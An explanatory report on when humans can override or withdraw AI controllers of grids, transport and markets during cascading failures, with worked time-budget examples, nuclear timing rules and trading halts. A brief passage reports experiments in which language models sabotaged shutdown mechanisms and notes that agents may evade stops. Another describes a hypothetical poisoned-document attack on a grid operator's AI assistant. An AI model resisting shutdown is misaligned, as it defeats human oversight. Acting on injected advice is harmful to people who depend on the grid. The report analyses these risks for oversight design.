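# Human override and withdrawal rules for AI-operated infrastructure during cascading failures

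## Cascading failures and the choices open to human operators

In a cascading failure, each part that fails puts more load or stress on the parts still working, so the failure spreads. Power grids, financial markets and transport networks are prone to this. When an overloaded power line disconnects, its current moves onto neighbouring lines. A fall in prices forces indebted investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. A broken-down train blocks the platform that the next four trains were due to use. Automated controllers already do much of the work of running such systems, and engineers are developing AI to do some of it. Rules on human override and withdrawal set out what people may do about a controller once a cascade begins (leave it alone, correct it, take over from it or disconnect it) and who has the right to choose.

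Infrastructure counts here as AI-operated only when a learned model chooses the control actions. This excludes a relay that opens a circuit at a preset current, because it follows a fixed rule, and a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand for a human dispatcher, because the dispatcher still chooses the actions.

### Four power lines

Suppose a city draws 1,000 megawatts (MW) through four identical lines, so that each carries 250 MW. Each line has a rating of 300 MW, the most it can carry continuously without overheating. One line trips, meaning that a protective relay disconnects it. Demand is still 1,000 MW and the current redistributes at once, so the other three lines now carry 333 MW each. They heat up, and their relays will disconnect them in turn unless somebody first reduces the total to 900 MW, the combined rating of the three lines. The simplest way to cut the extra 100 MW is load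 shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some electricity users to keep the rest of the grid running.

If nobody acts and a second line trips, the two remaining lines, with a joint rating of 600 MW, must carry the same 1,000 MW. Operators would then have to shed 400 MW of load to keep those lines within their rating. After a third trip, they would have to shed 700 MW. After the fourth, the whole city loses power. Real lines rarely share current this evenly, but each trip still removes capacity without reducing demand.

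Delay also rules out the less disruptive remedies. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written with grid, rail and air-traffic operators, uses the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. If the three lines will trip ten minutes after the overload begins, and a power station inside the city needs eight minutes to raise its output by 100 MW, the order to the power station must go out by minute two. Load shedding takes one minute, so that order can wait until minute nine. An operator who spends five minutes finding out what happened has lost the chance to use the power station, the remedy that would not have cut off any customers.

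Grid operators try to avoid this position. They check the network's limits both with everything in service and after the loss of some element, typically one, as Mussi and colleagues describe. To meet this test, the corridor could carry at most 900 MW with all four lines in service, or 225 MW a line, so that losing one would leave the other three at their rating. This limit reduces transfer by 100 MW on every ordinary day. The four lines in the example are therefore already running without the usual margin, perhaps because an earlier fault used it up.

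The sociologist Charles Perrow called this arrangement tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance in one part reaches the others quickly and there is little spare capacity or time to absorb it. Here the three surviving lines have 50 MW of room each, 150 MW in all, and must take on 250 MW. If the same four lines had been carrying 200 MW each, a trip would have moved 200 MW onto lines with 300 MW of room, and no second line would have failed. Perrow called accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system and can happen without anyone making a mistake.

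Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply the idea to AI in critical infrastructure. They note that AI often works within tightly coupled systems of machines and organisations, where failures escalate through electricity and telecommunications hubs. AI can also create new ways for failures to spread. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, define "cross-system cascade risk" to include spread through shared software and common models. For example, two cities whose power grids are not connected might buy the same controller from the same vendor, and one faulty update could make both controllers misjudge an overload in the same hour.

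### What an operator can do

Suppose a learned model runs the corridor and can start generators, discharge batteries and shed load. When the first line trips, the people responsible have five broad choices.

| Choice | What changes | In the four-line case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the controller running | Nothing. The AI goes on choosing actions | The operator relies on the AI to find 100 MW in time |
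| Override one action | A human command replaces one automated command | The AI is about to cut off a district with a hospital, and the operator picks another district |
| Take over fully | A human issues every command. The AI stays connected and can receive control back | The operator orders generation and load cuts by hand |
| Withdraw the AI | The AI can no longer send commands, and a fallback takes over | A preset scheme sheds load in fixed blocks |
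| Leave the shared system | An owner takes their own plant, orders or vehicles out | A power station in the city disconnects to protect its turbines |

An intervention is any human action that changes what the automated system is doing. An override is an intervention in which a human command replaces the automated one while the system keeps running, and a full takeover overrides all automated commands at once. "Withdrawal" can mean either removing the AI from control or removing one's own assets from the shared system, so rule-writers should say which they mean. The fallback is whatever takes over from the AI, such as a simpler controller, a manual procedure or a reduced service.

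Leaving the shared system can make sense for the participant that leaves but can harm everyone else. If the city's power station was producing 60 MW on top of what the three lines brought in, its disconnection raises the demand on the lines to 1,060 MW and the load to shed from 100 MW to 160 MW. Similarly, a trading firm that cancels its buy orders in a falling market limits its own losses but leaves the remaining sellers with fewer buyers.

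The drawback of withdrawing the AI is that the overload remains. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, quotes the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". A safe state is one the system can hold without the AI and without growing harm. For the city, that means three lines carrying no more than 900 MW. If the operator switches the AI off while 1,000 MW is still flowing, the grid is still heading for a blackout.

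### Missed stops and false stops

An operator can err by failing to intervene when intervention would have reduced the harm (a missed stop) or by intervening when leaving the system alone would have done less harm (a false stop). If the controller does nothing about the overload and the operator waits until a second line has failed, the missed stop causes the city to lose 300 MW of load that an earlier order would have saved.

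As an example of a false stop, suppose the controller has already ordered batteries in the city to discharge, which will bring the lines back to 300 MW each within four minutes, well before they trip. The operator sees 333 MW on three gauges, doesn't know about the batteries and unnecessarily cuts off 100 MW of customers. If the operator had disconnected the AI instead, and this had stopped the batteries from discharging, the false stop would have caused the cascade the operator feared.

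Perez finds both errors with a very simple stop control, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. But an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet, and Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons for a time because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

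After the death at Davis, the Boston authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, it was stopped within about two minutes. One rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked. The trade-off is that a more conspicuous button makes both rescue and misuse more likely.

Sharma and Pursiainen also write of errors of omission and commission, but they mean an AI system's failure to act when it should, or its wrong actions under pressure. It helps to distinguish these from human errors. An AI controller that ignores the overload makes an error of omission, but this counts as a missed stop only if a person could have stepped in and did not.

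Identifying either human error, a missed stop or a false stop, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is usually easier after a missed stop, because there is damage to investigate. After a false stop, nobody can observe what the batteries would have done, and the operator may sincerely believe that cutting off the customers saved the city.

### Modes of oversight

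Which error is likelier depends partly on the role that the rules give the human. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes:

- **Human approves** ("human in the loop"). The AI cannot carry out a high-impact action until a person agrees to it.
- **Human supervises** ("human on the loop"). The AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, override or reclaim control.
- **Human sets limits** ("human in command"). People fix the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works inside them.
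- **No human in the loop.** The AI acts without routine human involvement, within predefined safety constraints and with fallbacks behind it.

They treat the difference between approval and supervision as crucial, and it is easiest to see when the human is silent. Suppose the controller calculates that it should shed 100 MW while the operator is on the telephone to another control room. Under an approval rule, the command waits and the lines keep heating. Under supervision, the controller sheds the load and the city is safe. But if the controller has misread a sensor and no line has tripped, the approval rule spares 100 MW of customers a pointless cut that supervision would allow. An approval rule therefore protects against wrongful action by the AI but makes delay more dangerous, while supervision does the reverse.

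Sharma and Pursiainen match the modes to tasks. They would require human approval for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, where a mistake may do major harm. They would require human supervision for steady running and predictive maintenance, and they want people to set the limits during crises and disaster recovery. They would let AI operate without a human only for routine running and for physical stabilisation that must happen too fast for people, including preventing cascading electrical failures. A single infrastructure may use several modes at once or switch between them.

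The same paper argues that cascades tend to exceed what an AI system met in training, which is in tension with giving automation the fastest part of preventing them. The two can be reconciled by keeping the fast task narrow, such as holding a line below its rating, and proving the safeguards beforehand. The paper does make safety by design a condition, but that condition does not require a learned model, and a fixed rule may do the narrow task just as well. The scheme is also conceptual, drawn from standards and earlier literature, and Sharma and Pursiainen did not run a trial of operators working under the different modes.

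Limits set in advance can be combined with any of the other modes. In one version, which Thapa and colleagues call "bounded deployment", the AI system has restricted permissions and connections, limits on how far its mistakes can spread, ways to undo its actions, and points where it needs human approval. On the four lines, a bounded controller might be free to discharge batteries, need approval to shed load, and have no access to the relay settings.

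### Four kinds of stop

The modes describe the human's role. Perez separately classifies what a stop does to the machinery, drawing on escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents.

A *simple* stop takes effect immediately and is generally safe. On an escalator, for example, anyone can see the hazard and anyone may press the stop button.

A *sequenced* stop has to follow a set order, because an abrupt halt can itself cause damage. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and partly reacted material under control, and cutting the power may release them. Trained operators and engineered safety layers therefore shut it down step by step.

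A stop in one part of a network spreads to other parts. When one train halts, the trains behind it have to halt or divert. A passenger may notice the danger first, but the driver and the controllers have to coordinate the stop with the other traffic on the line.

AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks through software tools with little human involvement. Perez says they need a *distributed* stop. The developer, the company using the agent and the firm hosting it can each halt only part of the system, and work may continue in one place after somebody has stopped it in another. The system may also act to get around the stop.

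Perez does not rank these kinds by difficulty (a railway and a refinery are hard to stop in different ways), and he allows that real cases mix them. Power grids are not among his worked cases, but the four lines fit the networked kind well. If an operator opens the circuit on a hot line to save it from damage, the grid loses a second line, and the remaining two must carry 1,000 MW. If the corridor's controller were an agent running on a vendor's cloud service, its withdrawal would also be a distributed stop. The power stations feeding the lines would need their own safe shutdown sequence. A rule stating only that "the operator may stop the system" does not specify how to handle any of this.

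### What AI operates today

On transmission grids, AI mostly forecasts and advises. In the control rooms that Mussi and colleagues studied, engineers still explored remedies by hand and tested them in simulation, with little access to automated assistants. The industry partners proposed an AI assistant that would recommend actions against overloads. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives operators recommendations.

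Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that American utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that inconsistent or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. According to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more ambitious tools, including some to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into simulations and summarise the results, but do not operate the grid.

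The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) also presents AI as a help to grid operators, and ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, asked for mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports human operators and does not displace oversight. The request shows what the operators want, but it is weaker evidence of what happens in their control rooms. It is still consistent with the other accounts, in which people give the switching orders except in trials of learned grid controllers.

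An AI can still start a cascade through advice alone. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker corrupts a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator, short of time, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure, and neighbouring systems come under strain.

The evidence is thinner in trading. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April 2026 that firms had yet to deploy advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that pose a risk to the whole financial system, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly, CNA reported. The Bank is also testing whether AI agents might "herd" by selling together and deepening a fall. The committee was judging systemic risk, and its statement does not show how many orders learned models already place. Automated trading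 is old and widespread, but a program that sells when a price crosses a set level is ordinary software rather than a learned model.

In transport, AI operates some vehicles, but humans still largely control the networks. Autonomous road vehicles and ships, which Sharma and Pursiainen list among the uses of AI in infrastructure, choose their own movements. Mussi and colleagues report that skilled staff reschedule trains when something goes wrong, while railways explore options ranging from AI suggestions to systems that would reschedule traffic on their own. In air traffic, supervisors alone decide when to split or merge the sectors of airspace that controllers handle.

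### Fixed rules and learned models

Little infrastructure is AI-operated at the level of the whole network, so most of the evidence about overrides comes from older automation: protective relays, automatic trading halts, train brakes, aircraft autopilots and conventional trading programs. Much of this evidence also applies to AI, because power lines heat at the same rate whatever controls them, and operators need time to understand an alarm whether the controller is a relay or a neural network.

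Predictability carries over less well from relays to learned models. An engineer can look up the current at which a relay will trip and work out beforehand what it will do in extreme conditions. Nobody can predict a learned model's response to an unfamiliar overload from its settings, so an operator has less information for judging whether the model is about to fix the problem or make it worse.

Perez reviews experiments in which some leading language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models. The scenarios were artificial, and he takes them to show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. None of them involved a grid controller. Decades of experience with relays and brakes cannot settle whether an AI controller would resist being disconnected, because those devices were incapable of resisting.

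## Working out whether a human has time to act

A rule should leave a decision to a human only if the human can finish in time. The time budget is the test for this. It compares the time before harm becomes unavoidable with everything that has to happen first:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + physical effect + margin ≤ time before harm is unavoidable

The time an action takes to have a physical effect is easy to forget. In the four-line example, the power station takes eight minutes to raise its output, and even skilled control room operators cannot shorten that.

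When the clock starts also matters, and nuclear regulators, who have worked on this problem for decades, differ on it. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that starts the trouble. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that ONR counts from the moment the operator receives an indication of that event. The two starting points are nearly the same if an alarm sounds at once. But a learned controller might compensate for a failing component until it no longer can, and the first alarm would then reach the operator with most of the time already gone.

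### A fall in frequency

A grid's frequency falls whenever generators supply less power than customers draw. The generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down. The inertia constant measures this store of energy, as the number of seconds for which it could supply the system's full rated output. Before any reserve responds, the frequency falls at this rate:

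rate of change = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

Suppose a 30-gigawatt (GW) system running at 50 hertz (Hz), with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, loses 3 GW of generation. Its frequency falls at (3 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.625 Hz per second, so it drops by 1 Hz in 1.6 seconds. Calculating from stored energy gives the same answer. The system holds 30 × 4 = 120 gigajoules. A 1 Hz drop slows the machines by 2%, which releases about 4% of that energy, or 4.8 gigajoules, because energy varies with the square of speed. A 3 GW shortfall uses 4.8 gigajoules in 1.6 seconds.

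If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses generation equal to 10% of its load, and no reserves respond, its frequency falls to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. In continental Europe, relays start staged load shedding at that frequency. An operator could not read the alarm in that time, let alone diagnose the fault. Automatic reserves normally slow the fall, but they have to start without waiting for anyone. Wind and solar plants connected through power electronics usually add little inertia, so the frequency can fall even faster. With an inertia constant of 2 seconds, the same loss takes it to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. People therefore have to make their decisions beforehand, such as how much reserve to hold and where to set the relays.

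### Why the average is the wrong design figure

An overheating line leaves a crew minutes to act, which is enough time for some crews but not for others. Suppose the time from the first alarm to the crew's order follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 8 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the logarithm. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

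| Latest time for the order | Share of crews that meet it |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes (power station, four-line case) | 1% |
| 8 minutes (the median) | 50% |
| 9 minutes (load shedding, four-line case) | 58% |
| 9.6 minutes (the average) | 62% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 21.5 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 99% |

If a designer allowed the average time, 38% of crews would finish too late. Fast crews offset slow ones in the average, but a late crew can't use the minutes another crew saved in a different incident.

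A short delay can also do disproportionate harm. On the four lines, sending the load-shedding order at minute ten instead of minute nine raises the cut from 100 MW to 400 MW. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls an abrupt change caused by a small deviation a "cliff edge effect". Its guidance on calculating how a nuclear plant behaves in an accident describes a typical requirement of at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of results meet the safety criteria. That requirement applies to computer models of the plant, not to crews, but by the same reasoning a grid designer would use the 21.5-minute figure, or a later one if the harm were severe.

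Reducing the variation in how long crews take can help more than making them all slightly faster. Cutting the median time from 8 minutes to 7 raises the share of crews that meet a 15-minute deadline from 85% to 90%. Keeping the median at 8 minutes but halving the spread to 0.3 raises it to 98%. Drills and unambiguous alarms are therefore worth having even if they don't make the typical crew faster.

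Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes how nuclear analysts calculate an operator's time margin. They take the whole time window and subtract the delay before the operator's cue, the median response time and the time needed to carry out the action. If the margin is zero, half the crews are late, so a positive margin means little unless it is compared with the spread in crews' response times.

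### The 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators largely avoid the problem of slow crews by not relying on humans for the first half-hour. ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes, and to need no human help for about 30 minutes. It also quotes IAEA guidance that gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

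The rule limits what a plant's owner may assume when arguing that the plant is safe. Operators may still start a safety system before the automatic trigger does, or restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. An AI-operated grid could copy this one-way override only in part, because protective actions on a grid can themselves do harm, as when shedding load to protect the lines cuts power to a hospital.

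The 30 minutes is a design principle that makes owners install automatic systems large enough to cope alone. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after the onset, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, so it can't be used as a measurement of human speed on a grid or a railway.

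The 30-minute rule does not guarantee that a crew will be ready to act at minute 30. Suppose a safety system must start within 45 minutes of the alarm, and starting it by hand takes 10 minutes. If the crew needs 12 minutes to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, the owner still may not assume that the manual start begins before minute 30, so it ends at minute 40, five minutes before the deadline. If the crew needs 38 minutes, it finishes at minute 48 and misses the deadline, even though the plan satisfies the 30-minute rule.

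ONR allows exceptions to the rule. It accepts that a crane driver may respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already engaged in the task, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop. Controllers of a cascading network rarely have all three advantages. ONR is also revising the principles behind the rule, and its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a consultation draft.

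The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question in 1978 with *Item B-17*, a project to develop a time criterion for operator actions and determine whether plants had to automate them. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 set simple timing requirements for deciding, early in a design, whether operators or automatic systems should start the plant's protection. The society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) calculated separate intervals for diagnosis and for the operator's action.

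In 1995 the NRC's staff proposed to close the project by endorsing the 1994 edition of the standard. An NRC advisory committee advised against it because the technical basis was not available for review, and the staff agreed to consider alternatives. The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), in October 2024. It covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time requirements of manual actions. The committee's objection would also apply to a time limit for grid operators published without its technical basis.

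### Proving that crews are fast enough

Owners who want to rely on people have an incentive to overestimate how much time those people will have. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes two cases. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the owner increased its estimate of the time available to operators by assuming that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would stay usable for at least an hour after one. At Salem in New Jersey, the owner assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a new source of water after a small pipe break. The task was hardest when a particular valve failed to close, and the plant's simulator could not model that failure. The owner's analysis also ignored credible operator errors that would have delayed the switch.

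The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 guide to manual actions during fires, sets a stricter test. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The plant first times at least one randomly chosen established crew carrying out the action. It then allows extra time for whatever the demonstration left out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve or a colleague at the far end of the site.

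Six experts estimated that a sequence that took 24 minutes in the assumed demonstration would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. For a harder sequence that took 32 minutes, they estimated 43 to 60. The panel settled on allowing at least twice the demonstrated time, so an action that takes 20 minutes in the demonstration should have at least 40 minutes available. The NRC abandoned the rule for which it had convened the panel, and the guide does not require this margin.

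On the illustrative distribution above, doubling the demonstration crew's time works well only if that crew is typical. If it takes the median 8 minutes, the allowance is 16 minutes, which 88% of crews would meet. Only 64% would meet the 10-minute allowance set by a crew that takes 5 minutes. This is a good reason to follow the panel's advice against picking the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare.

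The method applies to AI-operated infrastructure better than the factor of two does. NRC's experts were thinking of people walking through a plant to turn valves and pull breakers. A grid operator is more likely to lose time to a flood of alarms, a busy telephone line or a controller that keeps changing the situation during the diagnosis, and a useful drill would include all three. The guide also says it may be impossible to show this way that complicated actions are reliable when there are tens of minutes at most, which is the situation in many cascades.

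### Whether faster AI advice restores human control

In the frequency example, having an AI adviser do the diagnosis would not give the operator enough time to decide. Even instant advice would leave only 1.6 seconds to read it, agree and act.

The objection is stronger for the overheating lines. If the AI cuts the median response from 8 minutes to 4, with the same spread, the share of crews that shed load by minute nine rises from 58% to 91%. But this assumes that crews accept the recommendation with almost no checking. If checking adds 3 minutes to the median, the share falls to 66%. An operator who doesn't check has in effect handed the decision to the AI, and would have no defence against the corrupted advice in the hypothetical attack that Thapa and colleagues describe. Checks probably take longest in unfamiliar situations, where a learned model is also most likely to be wrong.

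So faster advice restores control only where the operator can check it much faster than they could have worked it out themselves. If the system only tells them to open a particular circuit, they have nothing to check the advice against. A recommendation to discharge the batteries might come with an independent simulation of the resulting load on each line, and the operator can compare those loads with the lines' ratings in a few seconds.

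Warning crews earlier helps more than giving them faster advice. If a forecast alerts the crew 20 minutes before the lines become overloaded, they have 22 minutes from the alert to call on the power station, instead of 2. Working at their original speed, 95% of crews would then meet the deadline, instead of 1%. A forecast can give this warning for a heatwave or an evening peak in demand, but not for a lightning strike.

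### Who should decide at each speed

People can act within seconds if the decision is simple enough. When two airliners are on a collision course, an onboard system typically tells the pilot to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before their closest approach. Its designers assume that the pilot will begin to respond in about five seconds. The pilot has trained for that single response and does not have to diagnose anything. A controller deciding how to reroute a dozen aircraft needs far longer.

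The same kind of infrastructure can also fail at different speeds. The North American blackout of 2003 built up over more than an hour before its final minutes, while the Iberian blackout of 2025 went from the first large losses of generation to collapse in under a minute. A rule that assigns all "grid emergencies" to a human operator would suit the first blackout but leave the operator too little time to act in the second.

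When a human has no time to act, a fixed rule is better than an AI if one response is right almost every time, because engineers can test the rule in advance. An AI is worth considering when the best response depends on the state of the whole network. The times below are typical orders of magnitude, and a rule-writer would need to replace them with local measurements.

| Event | Time before harm | Who decides at the time | What people decide beforehand |
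|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading, order by order | Microseconds to milliseconds | AI or ordinary software, inside fixed limits | Limits on price, volume and losses |
| Short circuit on a power line | About a tenth of a second | Fixed rule | Relay settings |
| Fall in grid frequency after a large loss | One or two seconds | Fixed rule | Reserves and the order of load shedding |
| Two aircraft about to collide | 15 to 35 seconds | Fixed rule chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it | Training and the duty to comply |
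| Line overload with 10 minutes left | Minutes | AI within approved limits, with relays as a backstop | Which remedies the AI may use without asking |
| Line overload with 30 minutes or more left | Tens of minutes | Human, with AI advice, if drills show that crews are fast enough | Deadlines for each remedy |
| Too many aircraft heading for one sector of airspace | Tens of minutes to hours | Human, with AI forecasts | Staffing and traffic limits |

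## Setting trading halts before a market collapse

Regulators and stock exchanges choose the conditions for a trading halt in advance. A fixed rule pauses trading when those conditions are met, which leaves very little to anyone's judgement on the day. The pause gives potential buyers time to notice the lower price, check for bad news and send their orders.

The people who write the rule have to choose how far prices can fall before trading halts. If they allow too large a fall, the market may collapse before the halt, which is a missed stop. If they allow too small a fall, the halt may be a false stop that traps investors who need to sell, for instance because a lender has demanded cash by the end of the day. Traders who see a halt coming may also rush to sell before it, a problem that power lines don't have, since current does not flow differently because a relay is about to trip.

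### The American rules

The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The current rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, with its previous close. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, the triggers are:

| Level | Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
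| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Halt until the next trading day | Halt until the next trading day |

A halt stops trading on all US stock exchanges and in stock options and stock-index futures. Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day. If the index falls to 5,580 at 11 a.m., recovers, and falls to 5,580 again at 2 p.m., the second fall doesn't halt trading unless the index reaches 5,220.

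A separate rule, called limit up-limit down, covers individual stocks. It bars exchanges from executing trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company whose shares cost more than $3, the band is 5% either side for most of the day and 10% in the last 25 minutes. If the average is $40, the 5% band runs from $38 to $42. If heavy selling then brings the lowest asking price down to $38, the stock enters a "limit state". Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

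Because the band follows the average price, it limits sudden falls but not slow ones. A stock that loses 1% every five minutes will fall by more than 11% in an hour without reaching the bottom of its band.

Both rules apply only during regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time. If share prices collapse at 3 a.m., the market-wide rule can't halt trading until 9:30. S&P 500 futures, which trade through most of the night, have their own overnight limit of 7% in either direction. More share trading is falling outside regular hours as exchanges move towards trading almost around the clock. In early 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a plan by NYSE Arca, an exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, to trade for 22 hours each weekday. AI agents could trade through all of those hours, while many of the people who might buy from them are asleep.

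### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented trading pause during a market collapse lasted five seconds. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The programs involved were ordinary software, as far as the report describes them.

Prices were already falling that day because of fears about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. unfilled buy orders for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

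The volume rule turned out to be dangerous. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers, and the program sold more when volume rose. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% rule sells 900 in the next minute, but it sells 2,700 if those same contracts are resold until the volume reaches 30,000.

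The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes from 2:41. Waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers returned. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

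The pause probably helped futures recover. It interrupted the trading that was driving the sell program, and prices turned within seconds. But there is no comparison case, and buyers might have returned anyway at a price 5% lower. The large sell order also wasn't the only pressure on prices. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with orders he intended to cancel, including on that day.

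The pause did not protect individual stocks. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had switched off their trading programs because the price movements looked like errors, which left almost no buyers for some shares. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, briefly fell from about $40 to one cent. More than 20,000 trades across over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

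The market-wide rule of the time required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, so it did not take effect. Today's rule would have halted trading until about 3 p.m., because the S&P 500 fell to about 8.6% below its previous close. The halt would have prevented many of the absurd trades, but it would also have interrupted a recovery already under way. A price band would have been more precise, since Accenture could not have traded below roughly $38 without a pause.

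### Whether halts calm markets or hasten selling

A trading halt may attract selling as the market nears its trigger, which is called the magnet effect. Suppose the S&P 500 has fallen from 6,000 to 5,640, about 1% above the Level 1 trigger, and a trader has to sell before the end of the day. Selling immediately will cost the trader 0.3% because buyers are scarce. If the halt comes first, the trader expects to sell at a price 2% lower afterwards. Selling immediately is cheaper if the chance of a halt is above 15%, since 15% of 2% is 0.3%. Each such sale pushes the index closer to the trigger, which raises the chance of a halt and gives other traders more reason to sell.

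Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed in theory that traders may bring their orders forward when they fear a halt will stop them from trading. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), modelled a whole market with a halt rule. In the model, the rule narrows the daily price range but makes prices more volatile and the market more likely to reach the trigger. Both papers' results depend on modelling assumptions about who needs to sell and how investors disagree.

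China's market-wide trading halt rule took effect in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m., and trading reopened at 9:57 and closed for the day about two minutes later. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt.

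The spacing of the triggers probably contributed. A Chinese index that had fallen from 100 to 95 needed to lose only another 2.1% to reach 93 and close the market, so anyone still holding shares had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. A US index has to lose another 6.5% to fall from the first trigger at 93 to the second at 87. But the selling also coincided with weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and two days of trading are too few to tell how much of it the rule caused.

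The American rule had its first real test since regulators adopted the present levels when the coronavirus spread in March 2020.

| Date | Time of Level 1 halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

None of these days reached Level 2. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members had helped run the system they were judging. Comparing volatility before and after a halt is also weak evidence, because halts happen at moments of unusual stress, which tends to ease somewhat whether or not anyone intervenes.

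The March halts also give little information about the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as the trigger approaches. On 16 March the halt came about one second after the opening, so most of the fall had happened while the stock market was closed and traders had no time to rush. The only day with hours of trading before the halt was 18 March. The index fell further after reopening that day, then recovered enough to close above the trigger.

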